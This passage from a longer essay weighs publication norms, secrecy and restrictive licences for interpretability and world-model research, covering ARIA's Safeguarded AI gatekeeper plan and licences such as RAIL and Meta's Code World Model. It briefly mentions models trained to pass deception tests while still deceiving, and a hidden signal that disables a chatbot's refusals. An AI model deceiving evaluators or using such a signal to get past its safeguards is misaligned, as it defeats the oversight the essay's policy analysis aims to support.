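They weighed this against the ways interpretability could raise capability. They knew of no case where making a network readable had directly improved it, but they cited two papers whose researchers confirmed that Anthropic's work on induction heads was a core motivation. Better tools might also speed up ordinary engineering, because a company that can see whether a network has learned a concept can adjust its training sooner.

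Hobbhahn and Chan consider foundational insights into how networks work to be the riskiest category, since these can change how everyone designs or trains networks. Techniques for detecting something inside a network, such as probes, seem less risky. A paper that finds one more circuit of a familiar kind carries very little risk.

Their hardest example is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. A breakthrough could make LLMs much easier to understand, but it might also cut the computation transformers need by a factor of ten. They think a sparse code for reading the features would be less likely to raise capability than a fundamental insight into how transformers store them.

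Most findings have little effect and a few have an enormous one, so a group's record of harmless publications is weak evidence that its next one will be safe. If one finding in fifty is dangerous to publish, a group that publishes five at random still has about a 90% chance of doing no harm (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90).

"Publishing" also covers several different acts:

| Where the work appears | Likely readers | Main advantage or drawback |
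|---|---|---|
| A private document | A small circle trusted to keep it confidential | Usually leaves out newcomers |
| LessWrong or the AI Alignment Forum | Probably the highest share of safety researchers of any public venue | Academics rarely count it as research |
| A public preprint | Academics in general | Makes academic recognition possible |
| A major conference | The widest and most varied readership | Brings the most prestige |

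These levels can blur. Neel Nanda's analysis of grokking spread widely among academics after a Twitter thread about it went viral.

Hobbhahn and Chan partly acknowledge a difficulty with the proposal. They suspect that an interpretability tool's value for capability is roughly proportional to its value for alignment. If the proportion were exact, every finding would have the same ratio of benefit to risk, and the ratio couldn't distinguish one finding from another. The rule therefore works only for findings with an unusual ratio. One commenter doubted that anyone could identify these in advance, and expected the answer to become clear only years after publication, once the field had worked out all the insight's uses.

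### How much publication norms matter

Another commenter thought the discussion was overdone. The commenter argued that because few people work on interpretability and many work on capability, publishing interpretability work should help safety relatively more than capability, unless the work is unusually useful for capability. The commenter saw no evidence that it was, and thought LessWrong rewarded caution too much. A contributor to the post identified only as Richard would publish almost all interpretability work and considered the concern much less important than many others.

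A third participant replied that norms like these could change the speed of capability progress by about 10%. Depending on how dangerous one thinks AI is, that could raise or lower the chance of human extinction by between 0.1% and 1%. The participant gave no calculation for the 10%, so it is best read as one informed person's guess. The sceptical commenter agreed that norms could have a substantial effect, but thought they would also slow interpretability, which would make them a bad trade.

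An example with invented numbers shows how both could be right. Suppose a dangerous AI system is five years away and the technique for controlling it is four years away. Norms that slow capability by 10% delay the system to about 5.6 years. If they also slow interpretability by 30%, the technique takes 5.7 years and arrives nearly two months too late. If they slow interpretability by only 10%, the technique takes 4.4 years, and its lead grows from 12 months to more than 13. The 10% estimate is of little use without a matching estimate for safety research, which nobody in the discussion offered.

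The two commenters disagreed about a smaller question that a survey could settle. If good machine-learning engineers were asked what to read to improve at their work, would anything by Chris Olah, Anthropic's best-known interpretability researcher, be among the ten most common answers? The sceptic put the odds at about 4 to 1 against. The survey would show how useful engineers find interpretability, but it would miss a single paper that helped one group enormously.

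Two other researchers whom Hobbhahn and Chan consulted thought that what to work on mattered more than where to publish it. Stephen Casper argued that if work is too risky to publish, it is often better not to do it. He also noted that methods that make a network more interpretable tend to make it less capable, and that publishing them may be especially important when they do. Later measurements of weight-sparse transformers fit this pattern. Nanda was "pretty opposed to secrecy or paralysis" and considered "do no harm" an unrealistic standard for a growing field. He would ask whether a result directly helps someone who works on capabilities without helping anyone understand networks better.

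Publication norms also constrain only the people who accept them. A commenter with students at the University of Melbourne pointed out that academics will publish something regardless, and preferred that they publish interpretability work. But recruiting academics would weaken the safety community's influence over publication, since most would choose projects for interest or prestige.

### A closed network

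Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, supports interpretability research but expects it to become dangerous if it succeeds. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), he predicts that researchers who come to understand AI well enough to make a real difference to safety will first stumble on serious capability improvements. He wants them to keep their work closed once it could significantly advance the frontier.

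Closed research can still be shared across organisations. Soares proposes a network whose members share freely with each other and commit not to use what they learn to advance capabilities. In his contribution to Hobbhahn and Chan's post, he says he would build a large community like this if he had "magic coordination powers".

He concedes that sharing research less widely slows it down and would hinder the growth of a field he wants to grow. He also accepts that open publication could in principle improve the odds of a good outcome even if it brings powerful AI sooner, though he suspects that it doesn't. He thinks it is much more important to close research aimed directly at capabilities than to close interpretability research. In 2023 he guessed that interpretability was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve AI systems, so his proposal is mainly a plan for later.

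Withholding dangerous work is hard to time, because researchers would have to recognise the danger before publishing the decisive part. The work on induction heads looked like a description of how transformers copy text, but within months induction heads had become a design target for H3. A group that suddenly stops publishing also signals to its rivals that it may have found something.

One commenter on Soares's post raised the concern that researchers who worry about alignment would slow down or stop sharing their work, while those who expect more capable systems to be safe automatically would continue to work openly. The least cautious people might then make the fastest progress.

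Another commenter argued that interpretability is mostly a matter of building tools rather than searching for one big insight, and that tools improve when thousands of people use them, complain about them and fix small faults, as happened with the open-source software that engineers use to train networks. The commenter would accept AI capability arriving six months earlier if it meant that engineers could easily look inside their models and regularly did. Keeping research private does much more harm if the important result is a library of code that needs years of use than if it fits on a page.

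The network would also depend on promises that outsiders can't check. A member at an AI company might sincerely keep the promise and still face pressure from colleagues who are most excited by results that improve their products. Commenters on Hobbhahn and Chan's post argued about whether Anthropic's interpretability team faced such pressure, but had little evidence either way.

### Review inside companies

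By early 2023, Olah had described in a forum comment how Anthropic decided what to publish. The company did not consider any research area safe to publish as a whole. It weighed the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of accelerating capability. It also had a formal procedure for difficult cases that might be information hazards, meaning true information that does harm when it spreads. Olah declined to say which kinds of work Anthropic thought safe because he considered it irresponsible to discuss this in detail.

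The procedure resembles Hobbhahn and Chan's proposal, but outsiders see only the papers that pass. They can't tell how often Anthropic withholds a paper or whether commercial interest affects the decision. A company has commercial reasons to keep a capability insight from competitors, so withholding a paper could reflect caution or ordinary trade secrecy. If the reason is trade secrecy, the company may still use the insight in its next model, and withholding the paper would not prevent the company from accelerating its own capabilities.

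Conjecture, an AI company in London, also had an information-hazard policy by early 2023. The policy was well enough known that someone asked on a forum that March which other organisations had one. These accounts are more than three years old, and it is unclear from public statements how either company makes these decisions in 2026.

### Safeguarded AI and its restricted arm

The UK's Safeguarded AI programme tried to build restrictions on publication into research on readable world models from the start. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder created by Act of Parliament, backed it with £59 million. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, set out the original plan, which was to let powerful AI systems act in the world only through a "gatekeeper". In outline, it works like this:

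1. Experts in a field, with help from AI systems, write a mathematical model of the environment and a specification of what counts as safe. People must be able to audit both.
2. A powerful AI system produces a controller for the task, together with a proof that the controller meets the specification.
3. A much simpler program checks the proof. Nobody has to trust the system that found it.
4. While the controller runs, a backup takes over whenever the safety check fails. The backup performs less well but stays safe in a wider range of situations.

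For a power grid, the specification might require the controller to have at most a one-in-a-million chance per day of causing a blackout that would not have happened if it had done nothing. The figure is invented, but Dalrymple defines harm by the same kind of comparison. The proof depends on the model being accurate. If a line's real limit is lower than the model's, the checker will accept a controller that overloads the line, so a person has to be able to read the model and notice the mistake.

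The programme divided its work by risk. Academic groups would develop the theory and the modelling language, exchanging ideas freely, while a single institution would do the machine learning, and much of its research would "not be public by default". ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the call for proposals for the machine learning work, gave misuse as the reason. A method for training AI systems that reliably meet any specification would also work for someone who specified something harmful.

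ARIA planned to give £18 million to one non-profit in the UK, on unusually strict conditions:

- The organisation would need a diverse board whose only mission was to make sure that decisions about developing, deploying and releasing its technology served humanity at large.
- It would need a process for reviewing every kind of release, including papers, commercial licences, model weights and online access to a model.
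- Its security would have to be good enough to stop the technology from spreading by accident or theft.
- Applicants had to explain how they would keep the non-profit structure from changing later, and how they would stop a restructuring or an exclusive licence from handing the inventions to somebody else.
- For-profit companies and universities could not host the work directly, because ARIA didn't expect them to meet its standards. They could set up an affiliated non-profit with a separate board.

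A group of social scientists elsewhere in the programme would look for ways the organisation's decisions about what to release could go wrong. Few proposals for controlling dual-use AI research describe in this much detail who would decide and how their decisions would be checked.

ARIA paid a handful of teams to develop full proposals, due on 1 October 2025, but never chose a winner. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published that November, David Dalrymple explained that general-purpose AI had improved faster than he expected. He said a dedicated team had become much less valuable because he now expected many of the capabilities it would develop to appear soon "by default". He already thought it more likely than not that no team would win, and they ended the competition after a colleague asked why they didn't simply stop.

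ARIA now lists the arm as cancelled. In May 2026, the new programme director, Ammann, confirmed in her revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, that the £18 million had moved to the programme's open-source tools for mathematical modelling and proof. She also judged that timely international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely.

The money for the most restricted part of the programme therefore went to an open one. Dalrymple hopes that leading AI companies will use the tools to train their next models. A model that trains on proofs has fewer ways to cheat, because a proof has to cover every case, whereas a program that passes a few tests may still be wrong. He calls this use of the tools a win for both sides, since models that are better at proofs make the tools more useful. He is deliberately accepting a capability gain because he expects it to favour safety.

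ARIA then also dropped its planned second call for applications in physical systems. It explained in an update on the website of its *Safeguarded AI* programme that events had disproved its hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not become openly available. It now puts £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects.

Because the restricted organisation never opened, nobody knows whether its board would have withstood commercial or political pressure. It was cancelled because its funder, after planning for secrecy in detail, concluded that others would soon have the same capability. Secrecy protects people only while nobody else has that capability. The funder's conclusion was a forecast about broad skills, such as writing mathematical models and finding proofs, which AI companies can improve by making their models better in general. A specific and surprising idea might stay undiscovered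 for much longer.

### What secrecy costs

Outside researchers have challenged several published findings, such as the claim that a network trained on taxi routes had learned an inaccurate map, and the role of induction heads in in-context learning. Hostile review matters more for safety claims than for most others, but a closed group that asks trusted colleagues to review its work will tend to choose people who share its assumptions.

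Closed groups also repeat each other's failures. If ten groups each spend three months on the same dead end, they spend thirty months of work learning what one group could have told the others after three. Soares's network would avoid much of this repetition among its members, but it would require telling more people.

Each additional person who knows a secret makes a leak more likely. If each person has a 1% chance per year of revealing it, carelessly or on purpose, the chance of a leak within a year is about 10% with 10 people and about 39% with 50.

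Meanwhile, others may find the same thing. If five outside groups each have a 20% chance per year of discovering the method, the chance that none of them does so in the first year is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Combined with the risk of a leak among 50 insiders, the chance that the secret survives the year is

0.8⁵ × 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.33 × 0.61 ≈ 20%

The calculation treats these events as independent, but they are probably linked, because groups that read the same papers tend to have the same ideas at about the same time. A short delay can still be worthwhile if somebody uses it to prepare a defence.

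Secrecy also gives power to the people who keep the secret. They decide who joins, which company hears of a result first and when the danger has passed, and the people affected by those decisions can't examine the reasons. If an AI company rediscovers the method and keeps it private too, the capability is in use while academics and regulators don't know it exists. ARIA at least required a board with a public mission. A network based on personal trust would need something similar, and neither Soares nor the commenters who suggested confidentiality agreements say who would supervise the network.

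### Three findings to publish or withhold

The case for secrecy is strongest for a compression algorithm, Ruthenis's own example of a hazardous idea, because a company could use it without keeping the result readable. Secrecy would also hinder scrutiny relatively little at first, because a small group can check a lossless compressor by itself, by measuring the compressed file and confirming that the restored file matches the original.

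The case for withholding a result is weaker if others would soon rediscover it. Training an LLM is already a search for better compression, and thousands of people work on it, so a modest improvement would probably appear elsewhere within months. An insight as large as deep learning might not, and it would give whoever held it an extraordinary advantage. It would make sense for the discoverers to first tell a few trusted people, including someone with no stake in the project, and set a date to reconsider publishing. Nobody has announced an algorithm of that importance, and a paper that only defines a well-structured world model would leave most of the engineering undone.

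The method for training weight-sparse transformers should be public. The models need too much computation to be useful to a chatbot company, so keeping the method secret would have protected almost nothing. It would also have prevented outside researchers from testing whether the models' circuits can be trusted, which they are already doing.

Publishing a way to remove the computing penalty would need a separate decision. Software that made scattered weights fast on ordinary graphics processors could help companies build cheaper models, whether or not anyone could read them. A group that had both the recipe and the software could publish the recipe at once and take longer to decide about the software. But withholding the software might not achieve much, because Gao and colleagues already describe several possible speed-ups and chip companies have strong reasons to look for others.

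Researchers can publish a finding about one particular model, such as how it closes quotation marks, without much worry. The main risk is misjudging how general the finding is. Induction heads were easiest to study in small networks, but nearly every LLM turned out to have them.

Some findings about a model should go to its developer first. If a researcher finds an internal signal that switches off a public chatbot's refusals, an attacker with access to the weights could use it immediately. Security researchers usually report such a flaw privately and publish the details after the developer has had time to fix it. This works for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, but once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't repair their copies.

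A test that catches a model deceiving its users raises the opposite problem, because the developer may be the wrong person to tell. Hobbhahn and Chan warn that companies could train their models to pass a published test and end up with models that deceive in ways the test doesn't cover. They suggest holding some tests in reserve. An independent evaluator could publish how often the test catches deception in models built for research, but withhold the exact questions and probes from the companies whose models it will examine.

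## Restrictive licences and what they can bind

A research group can publish its work under a licence, which permits others to use it on stated terms. For premise 5, this looks like a compromise between secrecy and openness, because outside researchers could test the power-grid group's method but the chatbot company would not be allowed to use it.

Nobody seems to have proposed a restrictive licence specifically for interpretable or sparse world models. Ruthenis would have an obvious reason to, but *Research Agenda* relies on private messages for hazardous ideas and includes no plan to license the finished model. Existing proposals for restrictive licences come from the wider debate about releasing AI models, which has mostly been about misuse. *Stronger Together* (Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues, 2023) traces the best-known of these licences to the AI community's reaction to potential misuse.

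Vendrov and Kozak, in *A Viral License for AI Safety*, address the worry about acceleration more directly. They suggest that researchers share code and models under a licence that also covers anything people build on them. Whoever builds the first AI system with general human-level abilities would then probably have promised to follow certain safety practices.

### Three kinds of licence

A *research-only licence* allows research and forbids commercial use. The RAIL Initiative's *RAIL license generator frontend*, a website that helps developers draw up licences, offers one that lets people modify the work but only use it for academic and research purposes. This kind of licence best addresses the worry about acceleration because it excludes a chatbot company without anyone having to show that chatbots are harmful, but it would also exclude a grid operator that sells electricity.

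A *behavioural-use licence* can allow commercial use but forbids a list of harmful uses. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) argues for this approach. Ethical guidelines are voluntary, but a licence can give the developer a legal claim against people who misuse the work. The best-known family of these licences is RAIL (Responsible AI Licenses). Its restrictions also apply to anything people make from the licensed work, according to the group behind it, which is also called Responsible AI Licenses.

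Suppose a university releases a model under a licence that forbids using it to predict who will commit a crime. A start-up adapts the model for insurance, and a police supplier then adapts the start-up's version. The supplier has never dealt with the university, but the start-up had to include the ban in its own licence, so the supplier is supposed to obey it too.

A *copyleft licence* allows any use but requires people who share a modified version to share it on the same terms. The standard example is the General Public License (GPL), which Richard Stallman wrote for free software. If a company distributes a program that contains GPL code, it must let its customers see and change the whole program's source code. The Freedom of Development Project's *Fair AI Public License 1.0* applies similar ideas to AI models, including their weights and other products of training.

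Ordinary copyleft could make acceleration worse, because a company that improved the method would have to share the improvement with its competitors. A company can also avoid the GPL's duty to share by keeping the program on its own servers, as most chatbot companies do. A variant called the Affero GPL closes this gap by extending the duty to software that people use over a network.

Vendrov and Kozak want a licence that spreads the way copyleft does but has different requirements. A company that built on the licensed code might have to accept an outside safety audit, or warn the community a week before releasing a model. They also suggest a clause requiring a company to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that was close to building human-level AI. One reader doubted that anyone could turn such principles into terms clear enough for a company's lawyer to tell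 whether the company was complying.

### The Code World Model licence

Meta combined two of these approaches in its licence for the Code World Model, an LLM trained on records of what programs do. The *Code World Model License* (2025) allows only research use and also lists forbidden uses. It covers the documentation, the weights, the algorithms, and the code for training and running the model. People may copy, change and share all of this for free, but only for research that isn't primarily intended to make money. The same limit applies to the model's outputs, so a company can't use the model to write part of a commercial product or, it seems, to generate training data for a commercial LLM.

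Anyone who shares the model or something derived from it must do so under the same agreement and include a copy of it. People own their modifications, but this doesn't let them sell the result. If a student fine-tunes the model to find bugs and puts it online, a software company that downloads that version is still limited to noncommercial research.

The forbidden uses include fraud, malware, spam, disinformation, military work and practising medicine without a licence. Users must also tell the people they serve about any known dangers. Meta also forbids operating critical infrastructure, which it lists among the activities that risk death or injury. If the power-grid group had built its forecasting software with this model, grid operators could study the software but couldn't use it to run the grid, even though it was meant to make the grid safer.

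The licence's list of prohibited uses doesn't include training a more capable AI system. Only the general ban on commercial use keeps the model out of commercial LLMs. A non-profit laboratory could apparently start from the model to build a much stronger LLM purely for research.

The agreement takes effect when someone clicks "I Accept" or starts to use or share the materials. Meta can end it if the user breaks the terms, and the user must then delete the materials. It also ends if the user sues anyone claiming that the model infringes the user's own rights. Meta can change the terms with immediate effect, as long as the new ones are "similar in spirit", and continuing to use the model counts as accepting them. A research group starting a three-year project on the model therefore can't be sure which terms will apply at the end.

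### The BLOOM licence

BLOOM is a multilingual LLM that BigScience, an open research collaboration, released in 2022. Its licence permits uses beyond research. People may offer the model as an online service, change it, share the result, and add their own terms for the parts they changed. They may not use the model or its derivatives for the purposes listed in an attachment, which include breaking the law, spreading verifiably false information, and predicting whether a person will commit fraud or another crime.

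In a closely related licence, BigScience requires anyone who shares the model to include these restrictions as an "enforceable provision" in the agreement with the next user. Responsible AI Licenses' guide to that licence, *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, describes this as the only condition on how people share derivatives. According to SK Telecom's *BigScience RAIL Guide*, anyone who fine-tunes BLOOM must put the same or equivalent restrictions on the new model.

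BigScience also defines a derivative broadly. The definition covers a model trained on BLOOM's outputs to behave like BLOOM, even though it contains none of the original weights, but not a model trained from scratch with the same published method.

The remedy for a violation depends on how the licence phrases the restriction. If the user breaks a promise, the owner can sue for breach of contract but may have to prove a financial loss, which is difficult for something given away free. If the user breaks a condition of the permission to use the model, that permission may no longer apply, so further copying infringes copyright. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court accepted this reasoning for free software that controls model trains. BigCode, a related collaboration that builds models for programming, makes compliance a "condition" of the permission to use its model.

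Someone who sues, claiming that the model infringes their patent, loses only the patent licence under the BigScience terms, but all rights to the model under BigCode's.

### What developers actually use

Interpretability tools often come with fewer restrictions than the models they are used to study. Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope, a large collection of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models, under a Creative Commons licence that allows any use, including commercial use, as long as the user gives credit. The Gemma 2 models came with a list of prohibited uses. The Gemma Scope licence therefore allows a company to use the autoencoders to look for ideas for building a better LLM.

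In 2025, VERSES AI released the code for AXIOM, a world model that people can inspect, under its own restrictive academic research licence. AXIOM learns simple video games by modelling them as sets of interacting objects. The licence isn't evidence of a safety motive, because VERSES sells AI software and has an ordinary commercial reason to keep competitors from using its code.

McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, measured how common RAIL licences had become on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models:

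| Date | Repositories with a RAIL licence | Share of all licensed repositories |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 209 | 1% |
| January 2023 | 4,035 | 10% |
| January 2024 | 41,700 | 24% |

By January 2024, only the permissive Apache licence, at 38%, was more common than RAIL licences. Another 3,566 repositories used Meta's Llama 2 licence, which also forbids certain uses. But RAIL licences ranked only fourth by downloads, because some of the most popular models didn't use them.

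Many developers may also have inherited these restrictions rather than chosen them, so the growth doesn't mean that 41,700 developers decided to restrict their work. The most common type of model with such a licence generated images from text. Stable Diffusion, a popular model of this type, has behavioural-use restrictions that anyone who shares an adapted version must pass on.

McDuff and colleagues compared 77 clauses from seven licences. Almost all the licences forbade discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, and most covered privacy, but their other restrictions varied. The researchers also interviewed four developers who had used such licences, one of whom said that licensing was "not our expertise". They therefore recommend standard clauses that developers can select to suit a project, so that a medical model could have its own restrictions without anyone writing a new licence.

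*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) extends the survey to 1.7 million repositories, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. It lists several prominent model families, including Mistral, IBM's Granite, Alibaba's Qwen and Microsoft's Phi, whose licences have no behavioural-use clauses. A company that dislikes one model's restrictions can often switch to another.

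### A company rewrites the method

Suppose the power-grid group releases a paper, its training code and a trained model under a licence that forbids using them to train frontier LLMs. An existing licence, the *1-Clause BSD NON-AI License*, similarly forbids using the source code "for the purpose of training or improving machine learning algorithms". That wording would be far too broad for the group, because its code exists to train a model and other researchers would not be allowed to run it.

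The group therefore has to define a frontier LLM. It could set a threshold, such as 10²⁶ training operations. But a company could train a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, learn that the method works, and write its own code for a larger model. If the group instead banned using its code for any "highly capable" LLM, neither the group nor the company could be sure what the ban covered.

The chatbot company doesn't want to use the group's files at all. One of its engineers reads the paper and writes a description of the method, and a colleague who has never seen the group's code writes a new program from the description. Whether the group can stop this depends on which kind of legal right it has:

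| What the company does | Copyright | Contract | Patent on the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the group's code | Applies | Applies if the company accepted the licence | Applies |
| Builds on the group's trained model | Uncertain | Applies if the company accepted the licence | Depends on what the patent covers |
| Rewrites the method from the paper | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Applies |
| Rewrites the method after accepting the licence for the code | Applies only if the new code copies the old | Depends on the wording | Applies |
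| Discovers the method independently | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Usually applies |

Copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea, but not the idea. In the classic US case, *Baker v. Selden* (1879), the Supreme Court held that the copyright in a book explaining a new bookkeeping system stopped others from copying the book but not from using the system. Likewise, the grid group can stop people from copying its code and paper, but anyone may use the training method the paper explains.

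The trained model is a harder case because its weights are numbers that a computer calculated, and it is unclear whether anybody counts as their author. If nobody does, the group has no copyright in the weights and has to rely on contract.

A contract binds only those who agree to it, and the company didn't agree to a licence by reading a public paper. The group could ask readers to accept the licence before downloading the paper, but this wouldn't bind someone who heard the method explained at a conference. If an engineer at the company accepts the licence for the code, its wording matters. Meta's definition of its licensed materials includes "algorithms", so a lawyer might argue that reusing an algorithm breaks the agreement even if the engineer rewrites the code. The company would reply that Meta can't license an idea it doesn't own. Some US courts have also refused to enforce contracts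 that restrict copying that copyright law allows.

A patent could stop the rewritten version, because it gives its owner exclusive rights to an invention, usually for up to 20 years. The group could let researchers use the patented method free of charge and refuse permission to anyone training a frontier LLM. In most of Europe, it would have to apply for the patent before publishing the method, while US law allows up to a year after publication. Many patent offices also reject claims to pure mathematics, so the group would have to present its method as a technical process rather than a formula.

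Even a valid patent applies only in the countries that granted it, so the chatbot company might train its LLM elsewhere. The application becomes public, which helps people outside those countries learn the method. The group may also run out of money and sell the patent to someone willing to license it to the company.

The licence for Meta's Code World Model, for example, prohibits companies from putting the model in a product, but it does not cover the method used to train it. Meta's paper explains how the team recorded what programs do, so a company can make its own records in the same way and train a commercial LLM on them.

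### What rewriting costs

Suppose three engineers, each costing the company $50,000 a month, need two months to rewrite and test the group's method. That costs $300,000. If the method reduces the cost of a $100 million training run by 5%, it saves $5 million on the first run. The licence delays the company by two months at most, and by less if it would have rewritten the code anyway to fit its own systems.

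A licence on a trained model has more force because the model is expensive to replace. *Machine Learning, Ethics, and Open Source Licensing (Part II/II)*, a 2021 essay by Christopher Moran in The Gradient, cites an estimate that GPT-3 cost $4.6 million to train and points out that most developers adapt existing models instead of training their own. A small company avoiding a restriction on such a model would have to spend millions of dollars training its own or find another that is as good.

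Moran also explains why a company might keep an LLM even after a court found that the company had copied the code used to train it. A trained model doesn't automatically inherit the licence of the software that trained it, much as an artist who paints with a free image editor can sell the painting on any terms. A court could order the company to stop using the code, but the finished LLM might contain none of it.

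In 2021, a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo company Everalbum to delete data it had gathered without people's consent, along with the models it had trained on that data. The grid group could try to obtain the same remedy through a licence clause requiring users to delete any model trained in violation of its terms. The clause wouldn't bind a company that had worked only from the paper.

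### Whether anyone can enforce the restrictions

Vendrov and Kozak point to large companies that courts in several countries have forced to comply with the GPL, a copyleft licence, and pay damages. There seems to be no reported case of a developer winning damages or a court order for a breach of a behavioural-use clause in an AI licence. That could mean that users mostly obey, that developers don't notice violations, or that they notice but think a lawsuit would cost too much.

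Violations are hard to notice. A person who receives a scam email can't tell which model wrote it, and an outsider can't see what software a company used to train its LLM. Copied weights may at least resemble the originals in ways an expert could find. Rewriting a training method leaves much less evidence, because two programs that work the same way can look different and produce different weights.

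If the group suspects a company, somebody has to decide whether it broke the licence. Vendrov and Kozak suggest a committee of respected people in AI safety and policy, which could also maintain an automatic test for new code. The developers of ml5.js, a machine-learning library for beginners, proposed a committee to interpret a code of conduct that could change as new problems arose. They acknowledged that people who wanted a different interpretation could try to get onto the committee. The Hippocratic License, which addresses human-rights abuses, instead sends disputes to binding arbitration. A user who refuses arbitration or loses has three months before the licence ends.

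These procedures take time, and a capability gain spreads quickly. Suppose a company trains an LLM with the forbidden code in January, the group finds out in June, and an arbitrator rules in December. By then the company has been selling the model for most of a year, and its competitors may have worked out the method. Damages could compensate the group for a financial loss, but any competitors that had learned the method would still know it.

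### Arguments over vague terms and honest users

Kate Downing, a lawyer who works on open-source software, has criticised RAIL terms as vague and hard to enforce. *Behavioural use licensing won't fix the negative impacts of AI* (2022) quotes a sample clause from early proposals that forbids users to help spread "untrustworthy information, lies or propaganda". If they do so unintentionally, they must take countermeasures, including human staff. A small news website that used a model under this clause for translation would have to decide what counts as propaganda and hire someone to watch for it.

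Software developers argued about restrictive licences long before LLMs. A widely used licence for JSON software includes the sentence "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." According to Moran, IBM felt it had to ask for an exemption from this sentence before using a library that checks the quality of JavaScript code. In a talk about licences at the Apache Software Foundation, Burch recalls that its members debated the sentence at length, and that everyone eventually had to switch to a different version of the software. Nobody could say who would decide what was evil, or whether the answer depended on the country.

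The sentence did affect what large organisations used. It also caused a lot of work for people with no evil intentions, and once they had found a replacement, they had no reason to behave differently. The grid group could expect the same response from the chatbot company's lawyers, who would probably tell the company's engineers to avoid the code and work from the paper.

Moran thinks narrow restrictions can avoid this problem. A company can check whether it uses a model to infer someone's race for a criminal trial, but it can't check whether its work is good. But a narrow list permits any use its drafters didn't foresee. It is especially hard to use against acceleration, because building a better LLM wouldn't normally be listed as a harmful act.

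Even clear restrictions can block legitimate uses. One researcher who responded to yjernite's *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License* objected to the rule that users must disclose when a machine wrote their text. The researcher worked on linguistic steganography, the hiding of messages in ordinary-looking text. Disclosure would give away the secret, so the rule affected the whole field. Moran gives a similar example with the Do No Harm License, which excludes organisations involved in warfare or nuclear energy. A nuclear power station could not use a malware detector released under that licence, even though the public has a strong interest in the station's security.

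Supporters of open source object to any list of forbidden uses. Their definition of free software begins with the freedom to run a program for any purpose, and the Open Source Initiative rejects licences that discriminate against a field of work. Such lists can also be impractical. A large project may combine code from hundreds of people, and if each of them forbade something different, nobody could keep track of which uses of the whole program were allowed. Moran replies that many machine-learning projects depend on one or a few main authors, who could agree on their restrictions. He also notes that some developers no longer accept the freedom to use software for any purpose as a fixed principle.

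### Who a licence would deter

Restrictive licences are a weak defence against misuse, because criminals and hostile governments, the people a licence most needs to stop, will ignore them. They are more useful against acceleration. The companies that train the strongest LLMs have legal departments, assets that a court can seize and reputations to protect, so a restrictive licence would probably keep most of them from openly copying the group's code.

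But these companies also have the most engineers and can most easily write their own version. A commenter on Vendrov and Kozak's proposal argued that large companies carefully avoid GPL code and build closed replacements, so a safety licence might drive them away too. A reply defending the proposal said that GPL terms threaten a company's entire business of selling private software, while an audit or a week's notice is a small burden. The commenter partly accepted this. A company may comply if doing so is less of a burden than rewriting the code.

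With the earlier numbers, rewriting costs $300,000 and takes two months. A company might therefore accept a safety audit that costs $100,000 and takes a week, but it would not accept a ban on using the method in its best LLM. A group may therefore achieve more by requiring an audit than by demanding a ban. The audit would not slow capability gains, but it could add a safety check to them, which would help with premise 4 instead.

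A licence can also influence people without being enforced in court. The commenter liked the idea that even an unenforceable safety licence would put a reminder at the top of every project, although few people read licences. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* similarly argues that such licences show the computing community's commitment to responsible use. This signal might make it embarrassing for a company to use a method against its inventors' wishes. It would be more convincing if researchers also publicly named the companies that did so.

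### Controlling access instead

Lemley and a co-author (2025) distinguish legal from technical enforcement of AI terms of use in a law-review article. A developer that keeps a model on its own computers can refuse a request or close an account without going to court, but one that lets people download the weights has to rely on the licence afterwards.

In 2024 the NTIA, an agency that advises the US president on telecommunications and information policy, examined whether the government should restrict models with downloadable weights. It found that these models let more people take part in AI research, including those with little money, and reduced the control of a few large developers. But it also warned that people could copy and alter them, and spread instructions for misusing them, without the developer's knowledge. It concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, and recommended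 that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

US policy then moved further towards openness. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order under which the agency had written its report. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged developers to release open models, which it described as valuable to business, research and American influence abroad. Both documents left developers free to choose their own restrictions.

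A developer can gate access by requiring people to apply for the weights and choosing whom to approve. This works better than a click-through licence because the developer knows who has a copy and can turn down suspicious applicants. But gating fails if any recipient shares the weights. In early 2023 Meta gave the original LLaMA to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights on a public forum.

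An online service avoids that kind of leak, because users send questions and receive answers but never hold the weights. It would suit grid operators who only want forecasts, but not researchers checking whether the model is readable, who need to see and change its internal parts. The power-grid group could let a few of these researchers work on its own computers and record what they did. That would help protect a detailed model of a real grid, which a saboteur might want. The chatbot company would not need access to the model, because the paper would already contain everything it wanted.
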